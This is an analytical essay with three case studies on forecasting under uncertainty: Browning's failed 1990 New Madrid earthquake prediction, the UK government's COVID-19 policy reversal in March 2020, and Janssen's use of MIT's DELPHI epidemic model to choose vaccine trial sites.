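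Browning was a consultant from near Albuquerque, New Mexico, who advised businesses on climate. He had a first degree in mathematics and physics and a doctorate in zoology, but no standing in seismology. *Responses to Iben Browning's Prediction of a 1990 New Madrid, Missouri, Earthquake* (Spence, Herrmann and colleagues, 1993), the US Geological Survey's account of the episode, describes him as a popular lecturer who worked for the brokers PaineWebber and sold a newsletter for $225 a year.

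### How the prediction grew

In 1985 Browning made a table of "dates of geological danger" and marked the worst with up to four asterisks. The entry for 3 December 1990 had three asterisks but listed no fault or region. In February 1988 he told a business seminar in Atlanta that a damaging earthquake could strike near Memphis in early December 1990. By late 1989 he was naming New Madrid, a small Missouri town in the zone that produced three great earthquakes in the winter of 1811–12. His final prediction was a 50% chance of a magnitude 6.5 to 7.5 earthquake between 1 and 5 December. For the same days he gave Tokyo slightly better than even odds of a great earthquake, and the Hayward fault in California slightly worse than even odds of a large one.

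Browning based his prediction on tides. The Moon and Sun pull on solid rock as well as on the oceans, most strongly at new and full moon, and especially when the Moon is close to the Earth. Early in December 1990, the full moon, the Moon's closest approach and its most northerly position all fell within about three days. Browning thought such a peak could set off an earthquake on a fault that was already close to breaking. He used the tides to work out a date and a band of latitudes, then searched seismologists' work for highly stressed faults within the band. He also believed that the tides followed a 179-year cycle, which would bring back the conditions of 1811.

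Few people could check Browning's tidal argument, but anyone could understand a record of successful predictions. He claimed to have predicted the eruptions of Mount St. Helens in 1980 and Nevado del Ruiz in 1985, the Loma Prieta earthquake that damaged San Francisco in October 1989, and two earlier earthquakes. Indiana University Media School's *How the media covered the "earthquake"* traces the coverage in Memphis to a November 1989 newspaper item that introduced him as a scientist who had correctly predicted the San Francisco earthquake.

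Browning also had the support of David Stewart, who had a doctorate in geophysics and directed an earthquake centre at Southeast Missouri State University. In June 1990 Stewart sent officials and seismologists a 13-page memo that vouched for Browning's record. He put the odds of getting the date, place and size of the Loma Prieta earthquake right by luck at between 1 in 2,500 and 1 in 100,000. Reporters then quoted Stewart far more often than Browning. On 21 October, after months of coverage, two newspapers revealed that in 1976 he had promoted a psychic's prediction of an earthquake in North Carolina.

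### What the reviewers tested

In May 1990, state emergency officials asked the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council, which advises the director of the US Geological Survey, to assess the prediction. The council declined, as it had with most of the about 300 predictions it had received since 1977. In September the Survey asked for a full review. A working group of 11 wrote one in less than two weeks and released it on 18 October.

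The group first asked whether tides trigger earthquakes. Published studies disagreed, and several positive results had failed when researchers tested them on new data. One had come from a mathematical error. A study of earthquakes worldwide had found a link with the fortnightly tides, but it was so weak that it would appear if only one earthquake in 80 followed the tides. Even if the link was real, it would be almost useless for choosing a date, because the other 79 would occur regardless of the tides.

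The tide of December 1990 was also less unusual than Browning suggested. It was within 1% of peaks in December 1964 and December 1982, and no significant earthquake occurred on either date. At New Madrid it would add about 0.3 millibars more stress than a peak in January 1988, less than ordinary changes in air pressure often add. The 179-year cycle did not fit either, because the earlier peak that matched December 1990 came at the end of 1813, two years after the great earthquakes began. The group accepted that New Madrid faced a serious long-term hazard, but found no reason to think its faults were closer to breaking than many others in the same latitudes.

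The group then counted the earthquakes that had occurred within three days of Browning's danger dates and the eruptions within two days of them.

| Events counted | Total | Expected near his dates by chance | Found near his dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes of magnitude 6.5 or more, January 1986 to September 1990 | 164 | 10.6 | 12 |
| The same, from September 1985 | 182 | 13.7 | 14 |
| The same, from September 1985, latitudes 30–60° only | 55 | 4.2 | 3 |
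| Eruptions that began in 1985–1989 | 146 | 7.9 | 4 |

In the first row, the periods around his dates covered 112 of 1,732 days, so about 6.5% of the earthquakes should have fallen in them by chance. The actual count was barely higher, and the count for eruptions was lower than expected by chance.

Browning's claimed successes were also weak evidence that he could predict earthquakes or eruptions. An audience member taped the talk in which he supposedly predicted the Loma Prieta earthquake. He said there would probably be several earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more worldwide, and perhaps a volcano or two, around 16 October, but he did not mention San Francisco. The world has about 110 earthquakes above magnitude 6 a year, or 1.5 in an average five days, so earthquakes of that size were likely around any date. Stewart's long odds depended on Browning having named the place. Without a location,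 the prediction was much more likely to come true by chance. Browning did tell an audience in Portland that Mount St. Helens would probably erupt within about a week, and it erupted six days later. But the volcano had been having smaller eruptions since March, one side of it was swelling by about two metres a day, and geologists were already warning of a major eruption.

### How much belief the prediction deserved

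Two earthquakes of roughly the size Browning named had struck the New Madrid zone in the 178 years since 1812, one in 1843 and one in 1895. At that rate, the chance of another in any given five days is

(2 / 178) × (5 / 365) ≈ 1 in 6,500.

Other estimates vary with the method and the size of the earthquake. One gave a 40% to 63% chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6 or greater within 15 years, and the top of that range implies a chance of about 1 in 1,100 over five days. Seismologists at Memphis State University estimated the chance of a magnitude 7 earthquake at about 1 in 60,000 over two days, which is about 1 in 24,000 over five days.

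Raising the probability from 1 in 6,500 to an even chance takes a likelihood ratio of about 6,500. Even if the small surplus of earthquakes near Browning's dates was real, the first row of the table supports a ratio of only about 1.1, which would raise the probability to about 1 in 5,700.

Few residents had seen these counts, and it was not foolish to give a much-praised forecaster a little credit. Suppose a family thought in August that there was a 1% chance that his method worked as he claimed. The family would then put the chance of the earthquake at about 1 in 200, some 30 times the base rate. That might justify laying the china flat for a few days, which takes almost no effort, but probably not leaving the state. After 18 October even the 1% was hard to defend, because the reviewers had discredited the record it rested on.

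### What people did

In Missouri alone, school closures kept up to 40,000 students at home on 3 December. Some schools in the region closed for three days. Belief in the prediction was only part of the reason for closing. Most states in the region funded schools by attendance, so a school that expected empty classrooms could lose money by opening. One district wrote a disaster plan for the earthquake and then gave community pressure as its main reason for closing. An administrator who thought the prediction was nonsense could still have had good reason to close, because other people believed it.

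More than 1,000 firefighters, police officers and others took part in a mock disaster in St. Louis, and the National Guards of Missouri and Arkansas held earthquake drills in early December. A Red Cross chapter in the St. Louis area nearly ran out of its 230,000 preparedness guides. Households stored water, canned food and batteries. Authorities in New Madrid cancelled the Christmas parade. The Peabody Hotel in Memphis, usually full at that time of year, was about 15% occupied. State emergency agencies spent $200,000 responding to the prediction, and Spence and colleagues estimated the wider economic impact at many tens of millions of dollars.

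Events other than Browning's forecast also encouraged people to prepare for an earthquake. Loma Prieta had already sped up preparations in the Midwest. A federal report in the summer of 1990 estimated heavy losses in St. Louis from a large earthquake, and NBC broadcast a drama about an earthquake disaster in mid-November. A magnitude 4.7 earthquake near Cape Girardeau on 26 September alarmed many people, although the area had experienced nearly 20 of about that size since 1900 and this one fell outside the dates Browning had given for possible foreshocks. These events help explain why people were ready to listen to Browning, but not why applications to State Farm for earthquake cover in Missouri fell from about 2,000 a day before 3 December to about 50 a day afterwards. Such a sudden drop is nearly conclusive evidence that the date he gave influenced people's decisions to apply.

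### The hazard and the date

Some of these measures would have been sensible in any year. Because there was a fair chance of a magnitude 6 earthquake within 15 years, it made sense for cities to rehearse their response and for families to learn how to turn off the gas. Education Week (1990) reported that in late September the Arkansas education department recommended safety programmes for schools near the fault, while telling them there was no reason to expect an earthquake on 3 December. Insurance could also be worth having, depending on the price and the house, but only for someone who meant to keep it. Someone who bought a policy in November and dropped it in January would have been relying on Browning's prediction.

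Closing schools, leaving the region and cancelling a parade protect people for only a few days, so they made sense only if an earthquake was very likely on those particular days. Drills were useful on any date, but holding them in early December made the prediction look official.

The date may also have led people to make the wrong preparations. Last Word on Nothing's *Why humans suck at earthquake preparedness* (2015) argues that people prefer short-term fixes such as stockpiling food, although strengthening buildings is more likely to save lives. A deadline a few weeks away encourages that preference, because a family can stock up on food by December but can't easily strengthen its house in that time.

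### Whether the effects lasted

John Farley and his colleagues surveyed residents to find out how much of the preparation lasted. According to the grant abstract on Grantome, the surveys covered the St. Louis area, Cape Girardeau and Sikeston, and ran from six weeks before the predicted date until more than two years after it. Publicity was already intense by the first survey, and there was no baseline from before the prediction, so the surveys can show how far preparedness fell from its peak but not how much of that peak was due to Browning.

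How long the preparations lasted probably differs from one measure to another. Stored food expires and insurance comes up for renewal. Martello's *Seismologists Grumble About `Quack' Quake Predictions* also describes New Madrid residents reinforcing their windows, which would have stayed reinforced. The collapse in insurance applications shows that new buyers lost interest at once, but it doesn't show that existing buyers cancelled. When a magnitude 4.4 earthquake struck near New Madrid in May 1991, the concern soon passed.

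Spence and colleagues feared that the false alarm would make people apathetic about real earthquake risk, but they did not measure whether it did. The failed prediction should not have harmed trust in seismologists, who had publicly rejected it. Emergency agencies were at greater risk of losing trust because most of them handed out guides that did not mention the prediction, which may have led some residents to conclude that officials expected the earthquake.

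### Did the episode do good?

The Encyclopedia of Arkansas credits Browning with bringing greater earthquake awareness and disaster preparation to the region. Before the predicted date, Sikeston's director of public safety argued that even if Browning was wrong, people were finally listening, and the city planned to train at least a tenth of its 30,000 residents. After the date passed, Stewart's dean said that the region was better prepared than a year earlier, thanks to Stewart.

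But the prediction also did harm by frightening people for months. Emergency offices took thousands of calls, many from people close to panic. Jim Paxton, the editor of the Paducah Sun in Kentucky, banned earthquake stories from his paper in the week before the predicted date. He later wrote of "the breadth and the reality of the suffering" that he and other journalists had helped to cause. Officials also spent months fighting rumours when they could have been working on longer-term plans.

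Accounts also differ on whether a firmer rebuttal would have helped. LibreTexts' *A Mix of Science and Astrology* suggests that the council's rejection inadvertently built up the story. Spence and colleagues think the rejection came too late. They cite Memphis, where the university had attacked the prediction since the summer and the public seemed calmer. But they call this calm a subjective impression, and two of them were among the seismologists who had rebutted the prediction. The city's empty hotels and cancelled concerts are also some evidence against it. School closures and press coverage were growing well before the council's October review, so the review can't have started the panic.

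The benefits did not depend on anyone endorsing the predicted date. Memphis State sent out 10,000 preparedness kits and was the only distributor that systematically included a rebuttal of the prediction. But publicity about the prediction had created much of the demand for those kits, and a seismologist offering the same advice in an ordinary year would have had a smaller audience.

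## The British government's change of COVID-19 policy in March 2020

In March 2020 the British government's scientific advisers had to correct their estimates of the epidemic's timing. On 10 March they put Britain four to five weeks behind Italy, where the epidemic was already a crisis. On 16 March the government dropped its plan to hold off on broad restrictions and asked everyone to avoid unnecessary contact, and on 23 March it ordered people to stay at home. Dominic Cummings, then chief adviser to the prime minister, Boris Johnson, has said that he and a few colleagues with no training in epidemiology helped to force this change.

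### How doubling time sets the deadline

Early in an epidemic, infections grow by roughly the same proportion each day, so they double at regular intervals. Suppose COVID-19 patients occupy one-sixteenth of a country's intensive care beds. Their share rises to an eighth, a quarter, a half and then the whole, which is four doublings. If the number of patients doubles every six days, the beds run out in 24 days. If it doubles every three days, they run out in 12. In general,

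days left = doubling time × log₂(capacity / demand).

A government can't spend all of that time deciding. The modelling group SPI-M-O reported to the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which advises ministers in a crisis. SPI-M-O's *Consensus view on Covid-19* (2020) estimated that new measures would take two to three weeks to affect admissions to intensive care. Ministers with 24 days left therefore have three to ten days to decide, and with 12 days left they are already two to nine days late.

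Advisers can misjudge the deadline because they don't know how many people are ill. If there are four times as many patients as they think, the deadline is two doublings closer, which is 12 days if cases double every six days and six days if they double every three. They can also misjudge how fast cases are growing. If they think cases double every six days when they really double every three, they will think they have twice as much time as they do. The British advisers made both mistakes and corrected them about a week apart.

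Britain had reported 590 cases and ten deaths by 12 March, too few to create much sense of urgency. Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that people could not really grasp how quickly exponential growth would turn such numbers into very large ones.

### The plan to wait, and why it failed

The public inquiry led by the former judge Heather Hallett reported on these decisions in November 2025. Its executive summary, reprinted in the local blog East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), describes the government's plan, published on 3 March, to contain the virus by tracing contacts and then delay its spread with measures such as social distancing. SAGE advised ministers to hold back restrictions until the epidemic was nearer its peak. It wanted to limit social and economic harm, and Whitty and Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific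 adviser, doubted that people would comply for long. The Inquiry found no basis in behavioural science for this idea of fatigue. It also found that the government expected immunity to build up as the virus spread but was not trying to make it spread faster.

Some specialists already thought the plan would fail. In a paper dated 9 March, Steven Riley of Imperial College London urged the government to abandon mitigation (slowing the epidemic without stopping it) for intense control measures such as lockdown. Channel 4 News made the paper public that June in *UK government was advised to have lockdown two weeks earlier* (2020). Riley later testified that he had belonged to the government's peacetime modelling committee before 2020 (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 17 October 2023*, 2023).

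SAGE was less alarmed. At its meeting on 10 March, it estimated that Britain was four to five weeks behind Italy, or six to eight if the government introduced measures to slow the spread (*SAGE 14 minutes*, 2020).

Three days later SAGE realised that its data were five to seven days old. According to the published *SAGE 15 minutes* (2020), it concluded that Britain had more cases than expected and "may therefore be further ahead" on the epidemic curve. Another version of the minutes, *Fifteenth SAGE meeting on Wuhan Coronavirus (Covid-19)* (2020), omits "may". Both versions state that the time to the peak was broadly unchanged, which is hard to reconcile with being further along the same curve.

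The effect of such a lag depends on the doubling time. If cases double every six days, data that are five to seven days old understate the current number by a factor of about two. If they double every three days, the factor is between three and five. According to the Inquiry, SAGE had concluded by 13 March that there were several times as many cases as it had previously estimated. Limited testing could explain part of that gap, but the gap was also a hint that the epidemic was growing faster than SAGE assumed.

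A government dashboard of 15 March, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) summarises, compared the forecasts with hospital capacity. The NHS was planning for 5% of cases to need hospital treatment and 30% of those to need ventilation, or 15 ventilated patients for every 1,000 cases. The best mitigation could halve deaths, but patients at the peak would still need eight times as many critical care beds as the NHS could provide, even after adding beds.

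On 16 March SAGE changed its advice and called for more social distancing as soon as possible. *Sixteenth SAGE meeting on Wuhan Coronavirus (Covid-19)* (2020) attributes the change to accumulating data, including data on critical care capacity. Johnson announced the new measures that day and said that cases could double every five or six days.

That doubling time was too long. On 20 March SPI-M-O found that intensive care cases were doubling every three to five days, and thought London would very likely run out of intensive care beds by the end of the month even if new measures began at once. If the 55 patients in intensive care on 16 March doubled every six days, there would be about 280 after a fortnight. If they doubled every three and a half days, there would be 880.

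On 18 March SAGE advised closing schools and, according to *SAGE 17 minutes* (2020), expected to wait two or three weeks for reliable data on the measures already in place. Schools, pubs and restaurants closed from 20 March. By 23 March SAGE estimated the doubling time at three to four days, London had about ten days of intensive care capacity left, and almost 300 people had died. *Eighteenth SAGE meeting on Covid-19* (2020) noted that each infected person was passing the virus to more people than SAGE had thought. That evening Johnson announced the lockdown.

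### Who had new information

The government changed its policy on 16 March, before its advisers had corrected their estimate of the doubling time. The faster growth they later recognised therefore can't explain that change, though it can help to explain why a lockdown followed within a week.

By 16 March, ministers had a firmer comparison between the epidemic and hospital capacity. *SAGE 16 minutes* (2020) records that the NHS's capacity figures had become clear. The same day COBR, the government's crisis committee, minuted that further action should follow "on the basis of the NHS capacity model", as the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) quotes it. This is about the strongest evidence in the public record that hospital capacity drove the change of policy, because it is an official reason that the committee wrote down on the day. Simon Stevens, the head of NHS England, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry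 (2023) that he attended almost all the COBR meetings held early in 2020 but did not routinely join discussions about lockdowns. That may help explain why the comparison came so late.

Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College published *Report 9* on 16 March, and it is listed among that day's papers in *SAGE meetings, March 2020* (2022). The team used a computer simulation of how infection spreads through households, schools and workplaces. It estimated about 500,000 deaths if nobody changed their behaviour, according to The Times' *The blanket lockdown came at a huge economic cost to the UK*. Mitigation would isolate people with symptoms, quarantine their households and keep older people apart from others. Suppression would add distancing for the whole population, to reduce infections and keep them low. INGSA's *Prime Minister issues social distancing advisory, tells Britons to avoid non-essential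 contact* (2020) reports that the modelling behind Johnson's announcement suggested a cut in deaths from 260,000 to 20,000.

*Report 9* was published on 16 March, probably too late to change that day's decision, but the advisers had its main result sooner. Science|Business' *Report on March 12 warned of up to 250,000 deaths* dates the warning to four days earlier. Ferguson's team explained in *Report 9* why it had reached its conclusion only in the last few days. It had doubled its estimate of the demand for intensive care based on patients in Italy and Britain, and the NHS had become more certain of its limits. Doubling the expected demand brings the deadline forward by one doubling time of the epidemic.

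Italy therefore provided clinical data for the model as well as a public warning, including to the ministers who had been told that Britain was weeks behind. The accuracy of that estimate depended on the accuracy of the British case count, and Ferguson later told MPs that the advisers had "underestimated how far into the epidemic" the country was.

A week before the NHS's capacity figures became clear, Riley had reached much the same conclusion as Ferguson's team. The BBC's *February warning Covid could swamp NHS, inquiry told* reports that Graham Medley, who co-chaired the modelling group, told the Inquiry it was clear as early as February that the epidemic would overwhelm the NHS, and that civil servants would have known of the concern. Riley's paper is better evidence than Medley's testimony of what specialists could have concluded, because Riley wrote it before anyone knew the outcome.

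### What Downing Street's outsiders changed

Cummings had no scientific training. Ben Warner, a data scientist with a doctorate in physics, worked for him in Downing Street. Warner's brother Marc, also a physicist by training, ran Faculty, an AI company that did data work for the NHS during the epidemic. Cummings told MPs in May 2021 that he and colleagues sketched a new plan on a whiteboard in Johnson's study on the evening of 13 March and showed it to Johnson the next day. The sketch compared the existing plan, which would break the NHS, with a lockdown.

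The claim that they influenced Johnson passes a hoop test. Cummings and Ben Warner attended SAGE on 5 March, and *Fifteenth SAGE meeting on Wuhan Coronavirus (Covid-19)* lists Ben Warner as an observer on 13 March. He was listed again on 16 March. They had therefore heard the specialists, and they could speak to the prime minister. But Ben Warner would have attended those meetings whether or not he changed anyone's mind, so his presence adds only a little support. Marc Warner's part is harder to test, since neither list names him as an observer.

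Cummings has published a photograph of the whiteboard, which is stronger evidence than his memory. It shows what the group proposed but not what persuaded Johnson. *Statement of Evidence to Covid Inquiry* (Cummings, 2023) and *First Witness Statement of Ben Warner* (Warner, 2023) date from more than three years after the event, when both men knew how many people had died and whom the public blamed. Cummings's admission to MPs that he had failed by not raising the alarm sooner deserves more trust, because it makes him look worse.

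When the Inquiry reported in 2025, Cummings accused it of rewriting history and said that experts had "advised us to do almost nothing", according to the BBC. SAGE's minutes of 13 March do not support so strong a claim, because it wanted households with symptoms to isolate and older and vulnerable people to keep their distance soon. But the Inquiry agrees with him that SAGE had advised against wider restrictions at that stage.

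SAGE's own timetable is the strongest evidence against giving the group most of the credit. According to *SAGE 15 minutes*, SAGE was already considering further distancing to keep demand within NHS capacity. Its modellers were to discuss the options on Monday 16 March, and SAGE was to review them on Tuesday. SAGE gave the new advice on Monday, a day ahead of schedule. The advice would probably have changed at about the same time without the whiteboard.

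Downing Street's outsiders may still have made Johnson readier to accept SAGE's new advice. He acted on the day SAGE changed it, and might well have taken longer if he had first heard that Monday that his strategy would fail. At a doubling time of three to four days, a two-day delay means 40% to 60% more infections. It seems reasonable to credit the outsiders with bringing the decision forward by zero to a few days. They had little or no epidemiological data that SAGE lacked. They contributed by taking the hospital figures seriously and insisting on what those figures implied, which is closer to checking a forecast than to making one.

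### The estimate of 23,000 deaths

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the lockdown should have begun a week earlier. Its *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* cites modelling in which a lockdown on or just after 16 March leads to about 23,000 fewer deaths in England up to 1 July 2020, or 48% of the deaths in the first wave. The Inquiry also thought that introducing the milder measures of 16 March sooner might have made a mandatory lockdown shorter or unnecessary.

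Models of this kind use records such as deaths and hospital admissions to reconstruct how fast the virus was spreading. The modellers then move the fall in transmission to an earlier date and simulate the epidemic again. Ferguson gave MPs a simpler version of this reasoning in June 2020. Imperial College London's *Neil Ferguson talks modelling, lockdown and scientific advice with MPs* quotes him as saying that because the epidemic was doubling every three to four days, acting a week earlier would have cut deaths by at least half.

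Ferguson's arithmetic alone would suggest a larger effect. Infections double about twice in a week at that rate, so a lockdown a week earlier would have begun with a fifth to a third as many infections. A 48% cut corresponds to slightly less than one doubling. The measures of 16 March had probably slowed the spread before the lockdown began, which left less for the lockdown to prevent. Infections in care homes may also help explain the difference. The Independent's *Earlier lockdown in England could have saved more than 20,000 lives*, which covers a study with a similar result, says that these infections kept rising after the lockdown had reduced infections elsewhere.

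An opinion article in UnHerd (2025) calls the 48% estimate "simply not credible". It cites a meta-analysis in which lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by just over 3% on average, and a study in which countries that locked down earlier did not have lower excess deaths. These comparisons also have weaknesses. A country whose government expects a severe epidemic may lock down early and still have more deaths than one that was at little risk. An average over many countries also includes places that locked down when infections were rare or already falling, while infections in England were doubling twice a week.

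The critics have a stronger argument about voluntary behaviour. Many people in Britain were already staying at home by 23 March. If they did so because of the news, a model that attributes the whole fall in contact to government measures would overstate the effect of an order to stay at home. People might also have complied less on 16 March, when officials had confirmed 35 deaths, than a week later, when there were almost 300. Infections were growing so fast that it is hard to doubt an earlier order would have saved lives, but the figure of 23,000 is a model's estimate and needs a wide margin of error.

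The estimate also covers only the first wave. The BBC points out that the Inquiry does not claim an earlier lockdown would have reduced the 227,000 deaths in Britain over the whole pandemic, since some people who avoided infection in the spring could have caught the virus later.

### Whether the change could have come earlier

The change of belief between 12 and 16 March was justified. A minister who raised their estimate of the chance that mitigation would overwhelm the NHS from 30% to 95% was treating the new information as 44 times as likely if it would as if it would not. That is a large change for four days, but the forecast peak in demand was eight times the number of beds, so hospitals would have run out of beds even if the modellers had overestimated the peak by a factor of five.

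That comparison did not depend on the date of the peak. An epidemic that will need eight times the available beds is a disaster whether it peaks in May or July, so the government could have rejected mitigation before it knew how far Britain's epidemic had advanced. It needed only a rough estimate of severity and a count of beds. Riley's paper shows that a specialist could reach this conclusion by 9 March, so the Inquiry's view that the government should have acted sooner doesn't rest on hindsight alone.

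The doubling time was harder to know, but any official in Downing Street could have made a rough check using reported deaths. Ten reported deaths on 12 March would have become about 16 by 16 March at a six-day doubling time, and about 25 at a three-day one. COBR heard of 35 confirmed deaths and another 20 not yet announced. Such small counts are unreliable, and hospitals may have been getting better at recognising deaths from the virus, but the figures were still a good reason to plan for a doubling time of three days as well as six.

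SAGE estimated on 10 March that Britain was four to five weeks behind Italy. If measures took two to three weeks to relieve intensive care, ministers had only one to three weeks to act before it would be too late to avoid Italy's position. An error of a week or two in the estimate could have left them no time, and the advisers knew that Britain was testing too few people to measure its epidemic well. Whitty, meanwhile, did not want Britain to be the first country to abandon containment, and the Inquiry thought he was wrong to wait for the World Health Organization to accept that there was a pandemic.

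The government had reasons to hesitate. The stricter measures might have to last for about a year, according to PoliticsHome's report on the advice the government published, and nobody knew when a vaccine would arrive. Closing schools and businesses does serious harm, which grows each week. But a government can lift restrictions that turn out to be unnecessary, whereas if infections double every three days, a week's delay multiplies them by about five.

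SAGE had asked Imperial on 5 March to model possible triggers for bringing in measures. A trigger could have let ministers wait without guessing the date of the peak, if it allowed for the delay before measures work. If intensive care demand doubles every six days, it grows between five and eleven times during a delay of two to three weeks, so ministers would have to act before patients filled about a tenth of the beds. If it doubles every three days, it grows between 25 and 128 times, and ministers would have to act when patients filled less than 1% of the beds and hospitals still looked almost normal.

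## Choosing vaccine trial sites by forecast, 2020

Vaccine developers wanted to know where infections would soon be common, whereas governments, such as Britain's in March 2020, used epidemic forecasts to keep infections down. That summer Janssen, the pharmaceutical arm of Johnson & Johnson, had to choose locations for its phase III trial, the large final test of whether a vaccine works and is safe. It relied partly on forecasts from a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) led by Dimitris Bertsimas. The group worked in operations research, which uses mathematics to improve practical decisions, rather than in epidemiology.

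### Why infections shorten a trial

In a typical vaccine trial, half the volunteers get the vaccine and half get a placebo, and researchers compare how many in each group fall ill. The strength of the evidence depends mainly on how many volunteers fall ill. If 10 people fall ill in the placebo group and 4 in the vaccine group, the vaccine seems to prevent 60% of illness, but a useless vaccine would look at least that good about 9% of the time. If 117 fall ill in the placebo group and 47 in the vaccine group, the apparent efficacy is the same, but a useless vaccine would look that good in fewer than one in a million trials.

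The trial's timetable therefore depended on a number of cases. According to ABS-CBN News' *Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine advances, sparking optimism in race*, Janssen planned to test for 60% efficacy after 164 volunteers had fallen ill. If everyone enrols at the start, the wait is

weeks = cases needed / (volunteers × weekly rate × (1 − efficacy/2)),

where the weekly rate is the share of unvaccinated people who fall ill each week. For a vaccine with 60% efficacy, the last term is 0.7.

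| Volunteers | Weekly rate | Cases per week | Weeks to reach 164 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 14 | 12 |
| 60,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 21 | 8 |
| 40,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 28 | 6 |
| 20,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 14 | 12 |

Doubling the rate shortens the trial by six weeks, or lets the company enroll 20,000 fewer volunteers if it is willing to wait. But American regulators also wanted two months of safety data. A trial that reached its required number of cases after six weeks would still have to wait for those data, so it would save closer to three weeks.

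A vaccine trial needs a high infection rate while it is running, and last month's rate can be a poor guide to that. The review *Zika vaccines and therapeutics* explains that places with recent Zika outbreaks could be bad trial sites, because as many as 70% of people in some of them had already been infected, leaving too few who could still catch the disease. Participants at a 2017 World Health Organization meeting proposed forecasting where Zika would spread next.

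### How DELPHI worked

Bertsimas brought together more than 25 graduate students in March 2020 to work on the pandemic, as Park (2021), in *Behind Covid-19 vaccine development*, recounts. One of their first products was an epidemic model called DELPHI. Like most such models, it starts by dividing the population into people who are susceptible, exposed (infected but not yet contagious), infectious and recovered. Each day,

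new infections = α × γ(t) × S × I / N,

where S is the number of susceptible people, I the number of infectious people, N the population and α a basic infection rate. The last factor, γ(t), represents what governments and the public do about the epidemic.

DELPHI then follows infected people through more detailed groups, 11 in all. The modellers assumed that testing detected only 20% of infections and that 15% of detected cases went to hospital. They took most such figures from a review of more than 190 papers. For each area, they fitted only seven numbers to reported cases and deaths, giving recent days more weight. Most of DELPHI's structure comes from standard epidemiology, although Janssen and MIT often describe it as machine learning.

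The unusual part was γ(t), which follows a falling curve:

γ(t) = 1 − (2/π) arctan((t − t₀)/k).

Here t₀ is the midpoint of the response and k sets its speed. The curve equals 1.5 at k days before the midpoint, 1 at the midpoint and 0.5 at k days after it. Transmission therefore falls slowly at first, then quickly as restrictions take hold, then slowly again.

On its own, this curve can't represent a country that reopens, so the modellers estimated how much transmission remained on average under five levels of restriction. *Forecasting COVID-19 and Analyzing the Effect of Government Interventions* (2022) reports that stay-at-home orders were associated with 74% less transmission than no restrictions. If a government might ease its rules in August, the modellers could raise γ(t) from then by an amount based on the difference in transmission between the current and eased rules, and compare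 the result with a forecast in which nothing changed. Michael Li, who led the implementation, says that modelling government measures explicitly made the model usable for Janssen's trial (Li, in *Algorithms for Large-scale Data Analytics and Applications to the COVID-19 Pandemic*).

### From a forecast to a list of sites

A trial site needs staff, approvals, equipment and volunteers before it can give anyone a dose. Antidote's *5 Tips for Clinical Trial Site Selection* cites an average of 31 weeks from identifying a site to finishing its start-up, though Antidote sells recruitment services and the figure describes ordinary trials. Janssen had much less time. Its data scientists, under Najat Khan, began working with the MIT group in May 2020 for a trial due to start in September, so the first forecasts had to extend about four months ahead, long enough for an outbreak to rise and fall.

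The two teams met at least daily. Janssen collected data on cases, hospital admissions, deaths and testing rates, down to county level in some places. The MIT group ran forecasts under policies ranging from severe restrictions to none. According to Geospatial World's *Location Intelligence Vital to Johnson & Johnson’s Vaccine Development Program*, the clinical teams received the results as guidance while choosing trial locations.

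The basic rule was to prefer places with a high forecast case rate during the trial, but enrolment and opening dates also mattered. Suppose one city can enrol 400 volunteers and has a forecast weekly rate of 1 in 2,000, while another can enrol only 250 but has a rate of 1 in 1,000. The smaller site should produce 25% more cases, so it is the better choice if both open on time. If it would open a month late, the larger site may be better. Janssen weighed feasibility and speed of enrolment alongside the forecasts, wanted volunteers from different ethnic groups, and took advice from local investigators.

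Uncertainty about policy mattered less for the whole trial than for any one site. A city might have a rate of 1 in 800 if its government eased restrictions and 1 in 5,000 if it tightened them. Janssen could accept that uncertainty at many sites because the trial needed a certain total number of cases, which could come from any of them. Spreading the sites over several countries also reduced the risk that one government's lockdown would slow them all.

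### How accurate the forecasts were

*Data-Driven COVID-19 Vaccine Development for Janssen*, which Janssen funded, reports that site selection based on DELPHI identified hotspots with more than 90% accuracy in the second half of 2020. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the candidate sites became hotspots. If 85% of them did in the autumn surge, someone choosing at random would have been right 85% of the time.

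The model's other headline figures are median errors of 6% for cases and 11% for deaths over two weeks. In the group's early tests, these were errors in the running totals since the epidemic began, which change slowly. Suppose an area has had 100,000 cases, and a model forecasts 20,000 more over the next two weeks, but only 12,000 occur. The forecast total is only 7% too high, but the forecast of new cases, which is what a trial needs, is 67% too high. The figures also cover only two weeks, far short of four months.

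Some of the longer-range forecasts were impressive. On 17 April 2020, when Russia had reported 30,000 to 35,000 cases, the group forecast 225,000 to 235,000 by 12 May, and the count reached that range. Forecasts like this gave Janssen some reason to trust the model when the work began, although the group chose which ones to show.

Between June and August 2020, the epidemiologists Houdroge, Palmer and colleagues made projections for the same decision, covering 72 possible trial locations. They used Covasim, a model that simulates individual people and their contacts at home, school and work. For each location, they ran five scenarios and took the lowest and highest results as a range for 15 September to 31 October. *Frequent and unpredictable changes in COVID-19 policies and restrictions reduce the accuracy* (2023) reports that the number of diagnosed cases fell inside the range in 27 locations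 and outside it in 45.

In Paris, the model projected that tests would detect infection in 0.41% to 0.52% of the population over 30 days, but the actual figure was 3.70%. New York's figure of 0.18% fell within the projected range, but that range was wide, from almost zero to 0.64%. The projections were right in 25 of the 51 places where the modellers had correctly guessed future restrictions, and in only 2 of the other 21. After adjustment for other factors, correct guesses about policy were the only statistically significant predictor of success, though the size of the effect is very uncertain.

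The 90% and 37.5% figures measure different things, so they don't show that the operations researchers beat the epidemiologists. Covasim was tested on whether it got the number of cases within a range, and DELPHI on whether it identified places with many cases. A forecast that identified Paris as a hotspot but underestimated its outbreak sevenfold would pass DELPHI's test and fail Covasim's. A fair comparison would rank the same 72 places by each model's forecasts, made on the same date, and check which ranking better matched the actual rates.

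That comparison should be possible, at least for the areas that DELPHI covered. Bertsimas says that all of the model's predictions are public, and *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* gives this some support. It reviewed 386 models and found only eight, including DELPHI, that met its requirements, which included dated, downloadable forecasts of deaths for several countries at least four weeks ahead. The MIT group says that its model "compares favorably" with other leading models.

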